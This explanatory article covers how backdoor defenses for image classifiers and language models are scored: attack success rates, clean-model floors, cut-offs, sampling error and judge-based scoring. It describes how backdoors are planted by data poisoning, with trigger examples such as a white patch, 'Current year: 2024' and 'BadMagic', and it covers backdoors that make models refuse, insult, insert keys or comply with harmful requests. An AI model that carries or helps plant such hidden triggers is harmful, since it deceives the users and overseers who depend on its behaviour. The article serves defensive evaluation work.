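# Metrics for scoring backdoor detection and removal

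## What a backdoor evaluation has to measure

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern, a phrase or a transformation of the whole input. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, reviewed 183 papers published since 2018, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. It also re-ran a sample of the defenses under the same conditions and found that the results varied a great deal with the dataset, the network and the attack. A claim that a defense works therefore means little without knowing which metrics were used and which datasets, networks and attacks the defense was tested on.

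Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, including airplane, cat and ship. An attacker who can modify the training data picks some images at random, pastes a white square into the corner of each and changes their labels to "airplane". The trained model still classifies ordinary pictures of cats and ships correctly, but it classifies almost any picture with the white square as "airplane". The white square is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target class, the label that a backdoored classifier gives to triggered inputs.

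This recipe is called BadNets, and it requires altering very little data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks on a standard set of 50,000 training images. Four worked nearly every time once the attacker had altered 250 images, or 0.5% of the set.

An attacker can backdoor a text classifier in the same way. For example, if the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the attacker inserts the phrase "one wet Tuesday in Lisbon" into a few hundred negative reviews and labels them positive. After training, the model labels negative reviews containing the phrase as positive and labels all other reviews correctly. A model that generates text has no classes, so the attacker chooses a target output or behavior instead.

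In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt a face-recognition backdoor whose trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. The model identified 97.8% of ordinary faces correctly, but it identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as one person chosen by the attacker. A customer who had paid a contractor to train this model and tested it on held-out photographs would have seen the 97.8% accuracy but no sign of the backdoor.

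Later attacks use triggers that are harder to spot or reconstruct. Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image.

### Detection and repair

Defenders have to detect backdoors and repair models, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. A detector takes a model and returns a verdict, or a score that a threshold turns into a verdict. Repair, also called purification, mitigation or removal, takes a model and returns a changed one, ideally without the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Attention Distillation* that a model still contains its backdoor after a detector has found it. Discarding the model is not always possible. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues describe users who have only the infected model and some validation data, so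 they cannot retrain.

A verdict on a model can turn out in four ways. A clean model here is one with no planted backdoor.

| | Detector flags the model | Detector passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | true positive | false negative (missed backdoor) |
| Clean model | false positive (false alarm) | true negative |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it flags. If a detector flags 34 of 40 backdoored models and 9 of 60 clean models, its TPR is 85% and its FPR is 15%. Detectors that judge single inputs rather than whole models can be scored the same way, with triggered inputs in place of backdoored models and clean inputs in place of clean models.

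Each rate uses only one row, so neither can be inferred from the other. A program that flags every model has a TPR of 100%, and only a test on clean models would show that it flags those too. Abad and colleagues tested detectors on ten models they had poisoned, which can yield a TPR but no FPR.

### The methods and the test sets

Eight defenses turn up again and again in published comparisons:

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training for a while on a small set of clean examples, in the hope that the model forgets the trigger.
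- Fine-pruning, from Liu and colleagues, first deletes the neurons that stay nearly silent on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains.
- ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) looks for neurons whose weights, when slightly disturbed, most easily push the model into errors, and deletes those. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that backdoored models under such disturbance drift toward the target class even without the trigger.
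- NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes one copy of the model as a teacher, then trains the backdoored original to match the teacher's internal activation maps.
- I-BAU, the method of *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), searches for one disturbance that fools the model on many inputs at once and trains the model to resist it.
- SAU (shared adversarial unlearning), from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, searches for disturbed inputs that mislead the backdoored model and the model under repair into the same wrong answer, and trains those away.
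- ABL (anti-backdoor learning) sets aside the examples that the model learns suspiciously fast early in training, and later trains the model against them.
- Neural Cleanse computes, for every class, the smallest patch that would send all other images there. One class with an abnormally small patch counts as evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can then use the recovered patch to train the backdoor out.

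Unlike the other methods in this list, ABL starts from the poisoned training data and controls the training itself. It does not repair a finished model, although comparisons often rank it beside methods that do. Neural Cleanse both detects and repairs backdoors, and it normally runs the repair only if it has flagged the model. The other methods need a small amount of clean data, and the amount affects the score. Wu and Wang allowed 500 images, or 1% of the training set, in their main comparison. The NAD experiments used 5% as standard, and with 20%, NAD reduced the attacks' success rates to nearly zero.

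Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracies below for PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small image network, trained without any attack.

| Test set | Contents | Classes | Training / test images | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects, finer classes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 70.97% |
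| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 57.81% |

The full ImageNet-1K has over a million images in 1,000 classes and is a much harder test. Abad and colleagues found that only about 20% of the papers used it, while more than 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their own runs, NAD was among the best methods on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

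BackdoorBench is the closest thing the field has to a standard benchmark. Its public code base includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and it also provides a leaderboard and downloadable models. Wu and colleagues used it to score 11,492 attack-defense pairings across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. Most of the defenses do well against BadNets but noticeably worse against Blended, which is nearly as old, so testing a defense only on white-square triggers like those in BadNets is an easy test.

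### What an evaluator has to find out

The first question about a repaired model is whether the trigger still works. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The ASR depends at least as much on the set-up as on the defense. Liu and colleagues reported that fine-pruning cut the ASR to 0% in some cases, with a 0.4% drop in accuracy. Wu and Wang ran fine-pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and were left with an ASR of 5.34%. In the NAD paper, Li and colleagues ran the same defense against the same attack and dataset, with more clean data, and were left with 99.73%. They used a different, smaller network and suspected that its last layer had too few neurons to keep the backdoor separate from normal function. All of these figures may well be correct, but none of them gives the ASR of fine-pruning in general.

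A low ASR does not show that the backdoor is gone, because the standard test tries only the trigger the attacker used in training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that the original BadNets trigger succeeded only 8.92% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model after NAD. Alternative triggers that the attacker had never used in training succeeded 63.38% of the time on the same model.

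An evaluation also has to measure whether the repair, which changes the model's weights, makes the model worse at its intended task. Researchers usually report this as a drop in clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attribute the drop to removing the backdoor. That attribution is doubtful, because a defense can also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) ran the same defenses on clean twins, models trained with the same recipe, schedule and seed but without an effective backdoor. In a comparison of eight defenses against BadNets, seven lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and ABL destroyed it. SAU and I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's, while fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's by 2.10 points and the twin's by only 0.13. How much of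 the drop would also occur in a clean model therefore depends on the defense.

For a detector, the corresponding worry is that it flags clean models. How often it does so depends partly on what "clean" means. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans in models that nobody attacked. For instance, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an outsider can sometimes exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flags that model, the result counts as a false alarm in the table above, because nobody planted anything. The warning might still be useful to an owner who wants a sound model, but not to one who wants to know whether a supplier cheated.

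### What researchers report

Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defense papers at AI conferences and about 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR. Only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy, so at least 17% of the AI papers and 41% of the security papers must have reported ASR without it.

Some of these omissions have a harmless explanation. The survey pools detectors with repairs, and a pure detector produces no changed model whose accuracy could be checked. Metric names also vary across the field, so a count by metric will miss some papers that report the same measurement under another name. But the omission is serious for a repair, because it is easy to get a low ASR by ruining the model. If the attacker's target is "airplane", a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of 0%. The survey's own experiments on CIFAR-100 produced a similar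 result. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, a defense called AIBD would have looked perfect by its average ASR of 0.0%, but its average clean accuracy was 3.5%.

The effect of a defense on a clean model gets the least attention. Most of the 183 papers do not discuss it. The share that do has grown over the years, but the discussion is often vague. Abad and colleagues therefore included clean models in their own experiments. On CIFAR-100 these models averaged 68.3% clean accuracy after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. They ran every method at its default settings, which they say probably underrates several of them, so the gap may be due more to I-BAU's defaults than to the method itself. The effect on clean models still matters because most people who download a model do not know whether it has a backdoor. If they repair it as a precaution, they will most likely be repairing a clean model.

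## Measuring attack success after repair in classifiers

To measure the attack success rate, the evaluator adds the trigger to a set of test images, runs the repaired model and counts how many images come out as the target class. For an attack with one target class, the formula is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = k]

Here f is the model, T adds the trigger, k is the target class, and x₁ to xₙ are the test images whose true class is not k. The bracket is 1 when the model outputs k and 0 otherwise. A model that generates free text has no target class, so it needs other scoring rules. Two evaluators can get very different numbers from the same repaired model, mostly because they include different images in the denominator or compare the result with different baselines.

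### Which images count

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. If the target class is "airplane" and the evaluator puts the trigger on every test image, a clean model that never makes a mistake still gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, because 1,000 of those images show airplanes.

Suppose the target class makes up a share s of the test images, and the model recognizes a share r of that class with the trigger on. The score over all images is then s × r + (1 − s) × ASR. With s = 10% and r = 95%, a repaired model with a true ASR of 3% scores 12.2%, while a backdoored model with a true ASR of 98% still scores about 98%. Including target-class images therefore barely changes the score before repair but quadruples it afterward, which makes a good repair look mediocre. It also makes a repair look better if it damages the model's recognition of the target class, since missing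 half of those images lowers the score by about five points.

The size of the error depends on the number of classes. It is at most 1 point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny ImageNet, but on a balanced two-class task such as film reviews it is 50 points.

Many papers leave out the target class when measuring attack success rate (ASR). The formula in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) includes this restriction, and *BITE* (2022), on text attacks, counts only test items that do not already have the target label. Li and Gao (2024), in *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack*, removed all target-class samples before measuring. Other definitions are looser. In a 2023 survey of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues defined ASR as performance on a "fully poisoned dataset", which could include the target class.

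The 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues defines ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, also without mentioning the target class. In its experiments, two of the best methods, including NAD, left an ASR of roughly 10–18% on MNIST, which has ten classes, and 1% or less against the easier triggers on CIFAR-100. Counting images that already belong to the target class would produce about that pattern, but so would a backdoor that is harder to remove on MNIST. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right without knowing whether the denominator included target-class images.

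In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images of one class, such as trucks. The evaluator then has to compute the attack success rate (ASR) over triggered trucks only, because including other classes would lower it even if the model still classified every triggered truck as an airplane.

### The floor on a clean model

A clean model also sends some triggered images to the target class by mistake. The clean CIFAR-10 models that Xu and colleagues trained classified about 93.7% of ordinary images correctly. If the remaining 6.3% were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 0.7%. They measured an attack success rate of 0.77% with the BadNets trigger on a model trained without it, so the patch itself makes almost no difference. Other triggers change the input much more, which raises the rate on clean models.

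| Trigger | Task | ASR on a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | CIFAR-10 | 0.77% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | CIFAR-10 | 0.78% |
| Blended (second image mixed in) | CIFAR-10 | 2.6% |
| SIG (wave pattern over the whole image) | CIFAR-10 | up to 21.3% |
| Inserted word | text classification | 8–9% |
| Fixed sentence structure | text classification | 4–48% |
| Rewriting in a style, such as poetry | text classification | 79–91% |

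The image figures come from Xu and colleagues, who attribute the SIG models' high score to the wave pattern itself, although ten of the models' 50,000 images were poisoned. The text figures come from *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a model trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data with the same triggered texts. In one of the hate-speech tests, rewriting texts in the style of song lyrics succeeded 90.93% of the time on the backdoored model and 90.75% of the time on the clean one, so the backdoor added only 0.18 percentage points.

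They found two reasons for the high ASR floors. Rewriting can produce odd text unlike the training data, and they classed 21.1% of the test texts rewritten as poetry that way. Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. If a negative review becomes positive when rewritten as a poem, the model's positive label is correct but still counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

Whether a residual ASR of 3% suggests a surviving backdoor therefore depends on the trigger. For BadNets, it is about four times what a clean model would score, so some of the backdoor has probably survived. For Blended, it is roughly what a clean model would score, and for SIG it can be far below that. A repaired model can score lower than a clean one because some repairs train the model to resist the trigger, which ordinary training does not do.

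Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two models, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of the clean model|

The same subtraction works for a repaired model, with two reservations. The difference should appear beside the raw ASR, not replace it, because an ASR of 3% over a floor of 2.6% gives the same difference as 93% over a floor of 92.6%. The absolute value also hides whether the ASR is above or below the floor. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested CUBE, a defense that filters poisoned texts out of the training data. As a reference, they also trained models on data from which they had removed every poisoned text, which they could identify because they had planted them.

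| Text trigger | ASR without defense | ASR after CUBE | ASR after perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100% | 15.90% | 12.28% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24.01% | 15.35% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 86.08% | 45.61% | 32.46% |
| Rewriting in a style | 77.30% | 22.43% | 29.02% |

Without the last column, CUBE seems to have left a sizable backdoor in all four cases. The last column shows that the result for inserted words is nearly as good as possible, while the result for sentence structure is 13 points short. For style triggers, attack success was 6.6 points lower after CUBE than after perfect filtering, and an absolute difference would wrongly count this as 6.6 points of surviving backdoor.

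The floor has to come from a completely clean model, because even a few poisoned images can raise it. Xu and colleagues trained Blended models with ten poisoned images among 50,000, expecting that to be too few to matter. The average ASR was 13.4%, against a floor of 2.6%. With three poisoned images it was 5.8%, and with one it was 2.4%. For BadNets, ten images added only about 0.1 percentage points.

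Measuring the ASR again after repairing the clean model is also useful, because an owner who runs a repair as a precaution can end up with a working backdoor. Clean twins are mainly used to measure how much accuracy a repair loses, but Xu and colleagues also checked them for attack success. After repair with a method called NPD, three twins responded strongly to the trigger. Two BadNets twins reached an ASR of 99% and 71%, and a twin for another attack reached 64%. These twins contained ten poisoned images each, so NPD may have amplified a trace that was too faint to see before.

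### Whether the attack worked before the repair

A repair can be properly evaluated only if the attack worked beforehand, and some attacks don't. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet models with identical settings except for the random seed. Eight had attack success rates between 93.8% and 98.8%, but the other three reached only 75.1%, 64.1% and 36.9%. Those three had normal clean accuracy, so only a test with the trigger could identify them. When the researchers changed the training schedule so that the learning rate fell over time, all eleven attacks worked, which suggests that the failures came more from the benchmark's settings than from WaNet.

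Low poisoning rates cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues count an attack as installed if its ASR is at least 90% before the repair. By that rule, BadNets failed in all five runs at a 0.5% poisoning rate and all five at 1%. The four attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that nearly always worked at 0.5% used a different recipe. Attacks that leave the training labels correct are even weaker. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the ASR of one such attack on a hate-speech dataset rose from 0 to about 60% as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5% to 10%, so it would never have reached the 90% threshold. The same attack on film reviews came close to 100% with 1–2% of the data poisoned.

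Failed attacks distort averages, and the direction of the distortion depends on which average the evaluator reports. Suppose an attack is meant to backdoor ten models. It works on eight, which have an ASR of 96%, and fails on the other two, which have an ASR of 4%.

- A repair that does nothing leaves a mean ASR of 77.6%. Someone who assumes that all ten attacks started near 96% will credit the repair with a drop of 18 points. With a cut-off of 5%, the useless repair also has two "successes" out of ten.
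- A repair that brings every model down to 1% has a mean drop of only 76.6 points, because the two failed attacks had almost nothing to lose. On the eight real backdoors the drop is 95 points.

The remedy is to measure attack success on every model before the repair, leave the failed attacks out of the average and report how many there were. This matters when averaging over the poisoning rates in BackdoorBench, which go down to 0.1%.

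An evaluator could also avoid failed attacks by poisoning more data, but that can make the test easier for some repairs. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse first rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply. In one attack they examined closely, the backdoored model with 5% of the data poisoned already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more and removed the backdoor. A repair tested only on heavily poisoned models may therefore do worse against an attacker who poisons less data.

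### Robust accuracy

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero means that the classifier assigns no triggered image to the target class, but it may still misclassify those images. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their correct label. An image from a non-target class can't count toward both metrics, so on such images they add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share given some other wrong label.

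Take the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that are not airplanes, with the trigger on all of them:

| | Labeled "airplane" | Correct | Other wrong class | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8,820 | 120 | 60 | 98% | 1.3% |
| After repair A | 0 | 8,280 | 720 | 0% | 92% |
| After repair B | 0 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 0% | 40% |

Both repairs get a perfect attack success rate (ASR) score. But after repair B, an attacker can still use the trigger to make the model misclassify most trucks, though no longer as airplanes. For a traffic-sign reader, that may be nearly as bad as the original attack.

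Wu and colleagues found that the missing part was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, and they suggest that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Dataset difficulty explains part of the effect. A clean model classifies only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, so about 40 points would be missing even after a perfect repair. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because clean models do better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and the missing part was still larger on GTSRB. The most useful comparison is with a clean model's robust accuracy on the same triggered images, which accounts for both the difficulty of the dataset and whatever the trigger covers up.

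Robust accuracy also reveals repairs that reach a low ASR by ruining the model. Xu and colleagues guard against such repairs by requiring clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its level before the repair. An early version of their ANP code had produced models with 10% clean accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, and their success rule had counted these models as repaired.

### Attacks that shift every class

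In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each class as the next one, so airplanes become cars, cars become birds, and the last class becomes the first. There is no single target class to leave out, so all 10,000 test images count. The attack succeeds on a triggered image if the model outputs the class after the true one.

In an all-to-all attack, the model must classify an image correctly before it can reliably output the next class. If it misclassifies a car as a ship, it cannot shift the car to "bird". The ASR is therefore limited to roughly the model's accuracy, apart from a few mistakes that happen to land on the next class.

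Suppose a backdoored model recognizes 93% of images and shifts its prediction for every one of them when the trigger is present. Its ASR is 93%. A repair that lowers recognition to 70% but leaves the shift intact also lowers the ASR to about 70%, a 23-point drop, although none of the backdoor is gone. Dividing ASR by clean accuracy correctly gives 1 both before and after the repair. Robust accuracy also works, because it stays near zero until the shifting stops.

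The 90% rule for installed attacks needs the same correction. The clean model in BackdoorBench classifies under 58% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, so even a flawless all-to-all attack would fall short of 90% on that dataset.

### Cut-offs

Papers often turn the ASR into a verdict by calling a repair successful when the ASR falls below a cut-off. Both 5% and 10% are in use, and neither has much theory behind it. Xu and colleagues say that they chose 5% themselves, because it was far below the 96–97% of their undefended models. They ran several repairs on fourteen CIFAR-10 models, each trained separately with a BadNets backdoor:

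| Repair | Mean ASR left | Highest ASR left | Models at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.8% | 1.2% | 14 of 14 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% pruned | 1.6% | 4.5% | 14 of 14 |
| NAD | 2.2% | 13.8% | 13 of 14 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% pruned | 6.2% | 31.8% | 10 of 14 |
| ANP | 50.9% | 96.5% | 3 of 14 |

If the cut-off applies to the mean, NAD fails at 2% and passes at 5%, while the lighter fine-pruning fails at 5% and passes at 10%. But the lighter fine-pruning left one model on which the trigger still worked almost a third of the time. Someone with one model to repair cares more about that case than about the mean, so papers should report the number of repaired models and the worst result alongside the mean.

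A pass/fail verdict also hides differences in how much ASR remains after repair. In a separate set of eight models attacked with Blended, fine-pruning left a mean ASR of 13.0% and plain fine-tuning left 87.5%. Neither method brought any model below 5%, so counting the models under that threshold gives both methods the same score.

A bigger problem with a fixed cut-off is that it ignores the attack success rate measured on a clean model. A text classifier that Cui and colleagues trained without any poisoned data would fail cut-offs of 5% and 10% for all four triggers. Setting the cut-off a few points above the clean model's rate avoids this, but a model with a backdoor that still responds to other triggers could pass.

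### Sampling error

The ASR is a proportion from a finite test, so it has a margin of error. For a true ASR p and n triggered images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. At an ASR of 5%, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 200 images and 0.45 points with 9,000. Even with 9,000 images, repairs that score 4.8% and 5.2% fall on opposite sides of the 5% cut-off, though the difference between them is within the margin of error.

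The formula breaks down when the count is zero, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true ASR is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. So zero successes in n trials leave a 95% upper bound of about 3/n:

- With 9,000 images the bound is 0.03%, which is negligible.
- With 100 images it is 3%.
- With 50 images it is 6%, so even a perfect score cannot show that the ASR is below 5%. Tiny ImageNet has 50 test images per class, and a source-specific attack there leaves the evaluator with just those.

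These margins apply to a single model and do not cover differences between models, which are often larger. NAD's worst result in the table above was 13.8% against a mean of 2.2%, and the choice of test images could explain only a few tenths of a percentage point of that gap. The rule of three also applies to models. Neural Cleanse repaired all fourteen, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20% on new models of the same kind. Lowering that limit would require testing more trained models rather than more images.

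### Three scores from the same predictions

Suppose an evaluator repairs a CIFAR-10 model that has a Blended backdoor with the target "airplane", then puts the trigger on all 10,000 test images. The repaired model labels 930 of the 1,000 airplanes and 270 of the 9,000 other images "airplane". A clean model trained the same way gives that label to 234 of the same 9,000 images.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
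|---|---|---|
| ASR over all images | (930 + 270) / 10,000 | 12.0% |
| ASR without the target class | 270 / 9,000 | 3.0% |
| ASR above the floor | (270 − 234) / 9,000 | 0.4 points |

The first score fails both common cut-offs and the second passes both. The third comes from a difference of 36 images, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of about half a percentage point, so there is no good evidence that any of the backdoor remains. If the attack had been BadNets, the clean model would have sent only about 70 images to "airplane", and the repaired model's 270 would be clear evidence that the repair was incomplete.

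## Measuring attack success after repair in language models

A language model can carry out the same attack in many different words, so the evaluator first needs a rule for which responses count toward the attack success rate (ASR). For a classifier, the evaluator only has to check whether the output is the target class.

### Scoring rules

| Rule | What counts as a success | Typical errors | Suits |
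|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | the response contains one fixed string | misses the same behavior in other words | a planted string, such as a key in code |
| Keyword match | the response contains any phrase from a list | misses unlisted wordings, counts innocent uses of listed ones | fixed insults, rough counts of refusals |
| Trained classifier | a model trained for this one task labels the response harmful, or a refusal | unreliable on text unlike its training data | jailbreaks, refusals |
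| Model as judge | a general language model with written instructions picks a category or a score | depends on the instructions and the judge | slanted sentiment, overall answer quality |

Exact matching works well when the attacker needs one particular string. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trained two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, to insert a made-up API key into their code whenever the prompt contained a trigger. A response counted as a successful attack only if it contained that key. The same rule would fail for a backdoor that makes code insecure in general, because code can be insecure in many ways. Scoring that kind of backdoor would require a security scanner or a code reviewer.

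For two other behaviors, they took keyword lists from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoors in text-generating models. One is a fixed refusal, where the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests. Its list includes "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not", and a response containing any listed phrase counts as a refusal. This rule wrongly counts "The museum will not open on Monday" as a refusal and misses "I cannot help with that".

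Running the same rule on prompts without the trigger measures how often responses match it anyway, which Kim and colleagues call the accidental trigger rate. Their repair method, NEEDLE, edits the weights to remove the direction that the trigger produces in the model's internal activations. After they repaired a Gemma model that had learned to insult the user, 3.0% of responses matched the list whether or not the prompt contained the trigger, so there is no evidence that the trigger still worked. On a Qwen model with a refusal backdoor, 15.5% matched with the trigger and 0.5% without it, so part of that backdoor had survived.

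### The same repairs under two rules

In 2026 an independent researcher reproduced two removal methods and scored the results first by exact match and then with a judge. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat so that the phrase "Current year: 2024" made them answer any request with "I am sorry. I can not help with that."

Both methods first look for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that cause the backdoor behavior. They take a clean prompt, replace one head's activation with its average over triggered prompts, and measure how much more probable the fixed refusal becomes. Head ablation then sets the output of the most influential heads to zero. The steering-vector method adds up those heads' average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from the model's activations at one layer.

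The test used 256 triggered prompts that had played no part in the fine-tuning. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, put each response into one of four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small typos.
- Wrong: a false answer, or one that misses the question or ignores an instruction.
- Refused: an open refusal or an excuse.

| Repair | Model | Backdoor removed, by exact match | Backdoor removed, by judge |
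|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Llama-2 | 95% | 46% |
| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% |
| Head ablation | Llama-2 | 30% | 1% |

Most of the gap on Llama-2 came from refusals that were worded slightly differently. With 32 heads ablated, 58 of the 256 responses were variations on "We are sorry", and exact matching counted all of them as cured. With the steering vector at layer 20, the sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." made up 69.5% of all responses. A keyword list containing "sorry" would have caught both sets of refusals, but not the wrong answers.

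To put the judge's verdicts on the same scale as the ASR, the researcher defined a behavioral ASR:

behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal / share of good answers expected)

The expected share is what the model achieves when the trigger is absent. If a repair turns half the fixed refusals into normal answers and the other half into refusals with new wording, the exact-match ASR is 0% and the behavioral ASR is 50%. On Llama-2, 30.47% of answers were good after the steering vector, against an expected 65.63%:

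1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%

The repair lowered the behavioral ASR from 100% to about 54%. For Qwen, the calculation is 1 − 20.70 / 73.83 = 72.0%, down from 99.5%. The error in the rule used to calculate the ASR carries over to any composite score that uses the ASR, such as TrojAI's fidelity score.

The choice of rule also changed which repair looked best. On Llama-2, applying the vector at layer 20 scored best by exact match, but applying it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. The 95% and the 46% in the table therefore come from different layers. At layer 20, only about 3% of answers can have been good, so behavioral removal there was roughly 5%. Tuning the repair by exact match would have left the model still almost useless whenever the trigger appeared.

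Behavioral ASR does not distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the repair. If a repair removes the trigger's effect completely but makes the model worse at everything, the missing good answers still count as attack success. The four category counts should therefore be reported alongside behavioral ASR. With only 256 prompts, the Llama-2 figure also has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The study, by a single author, covers one type of backdoor, a fixed refusal, in two models of similar size. It shows that the gap between the rules can be very large, but not how large it usually is.

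### Checking the judge

The researcher labeled 280 responses by hand and compared them with the judge's labels. The labels differed on 24 responses, for 91.4% agreement. After reading the judge's explanations, the researcher attributed 13 of the disagreements to judge error and 11 to human error, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the human.

The 91.4% is safer to rely on than the higher figures. For those, one of the two parties settled the disagreements after seeing the other's reasoning, and the figures are correct only if both were right whenever they agreed. A second labeler who had not seen the judge's output would have been a stronger check.

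The kind of error the judge makes also matters. Confusing "good" with "strange" changes the behavioral ASR but not the count of refusals. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of normal responses, a perfectly repaired model will have an ASR of 4%. Scoring a clean model's responses with the same judge gives the floor for comparison, as scoring a clean model does for image triggers.

### Slanted sentiment

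*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes sentiment steering, one of the behaviors it tests, as tilting what a model writes about a topic. In the benchmark's training data, however, the target is the single sentence "You are stupid!". A keyword list can find that easily, but the result is weak evidence about a model that is only slightly harsher about one politician.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested that subtler case by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each response from 0 to 10, and they divided the ratings by 10. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13, and their strongest negative attack averaged 0.48. That attack used training answers written by GPT-4, with the slanted text appended to a normal answer.

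They then tried two defenses. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next, and the average score after using it was 0.44. CleanGen compares the model's word choices with those of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious ones, which lowered the average to 0.13. CROW's results varied widely. With 5% of the data poisoned, CROW cut the abortion score from 0.52 to 0.15, but the Biden score rose from 0.45 to 0.67 when all the data was poisoned.

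These scores measure average negativity, not the attack's success rate, so a score of 0.48 could mean that half the answers are vicious or that all of them are moderately critical. The two cases would call for different responses. The judge's instructions also cover only how negative the text is and don't name the topic, so an answer that defends Biden by attacking his critics could score as negative. Das and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings but suggest doing so in future work.

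The scale is even less useful for positive slants. The best result any of their attacks achieved was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model. Because the attacks change the score so little, it can hardly show whether a repair removed them.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak backdoor makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tests 99 harmful prompts and counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase. This reverses the keyword test used for refusal backdoors, so a refusal in unlisted words raises the ASR, and so does gibberish. A repair that reduces the model to gibberish would therefore score 0% on a refusal backdoor and 100% on a jailbreak backdoor. A classifier that detects harmful content avoids this problem.

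The floor is also much higher for jailbreaks, because many models comply with some harmful requests anyway. Li and colleagues measured the ASR on the original models and again after a BadNets-style attack that used the word "BadMagic" as its trigger:

| Model | Behavior | ASR, original model | ASR, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | fixed refusal | 0.2% | 94.5% |
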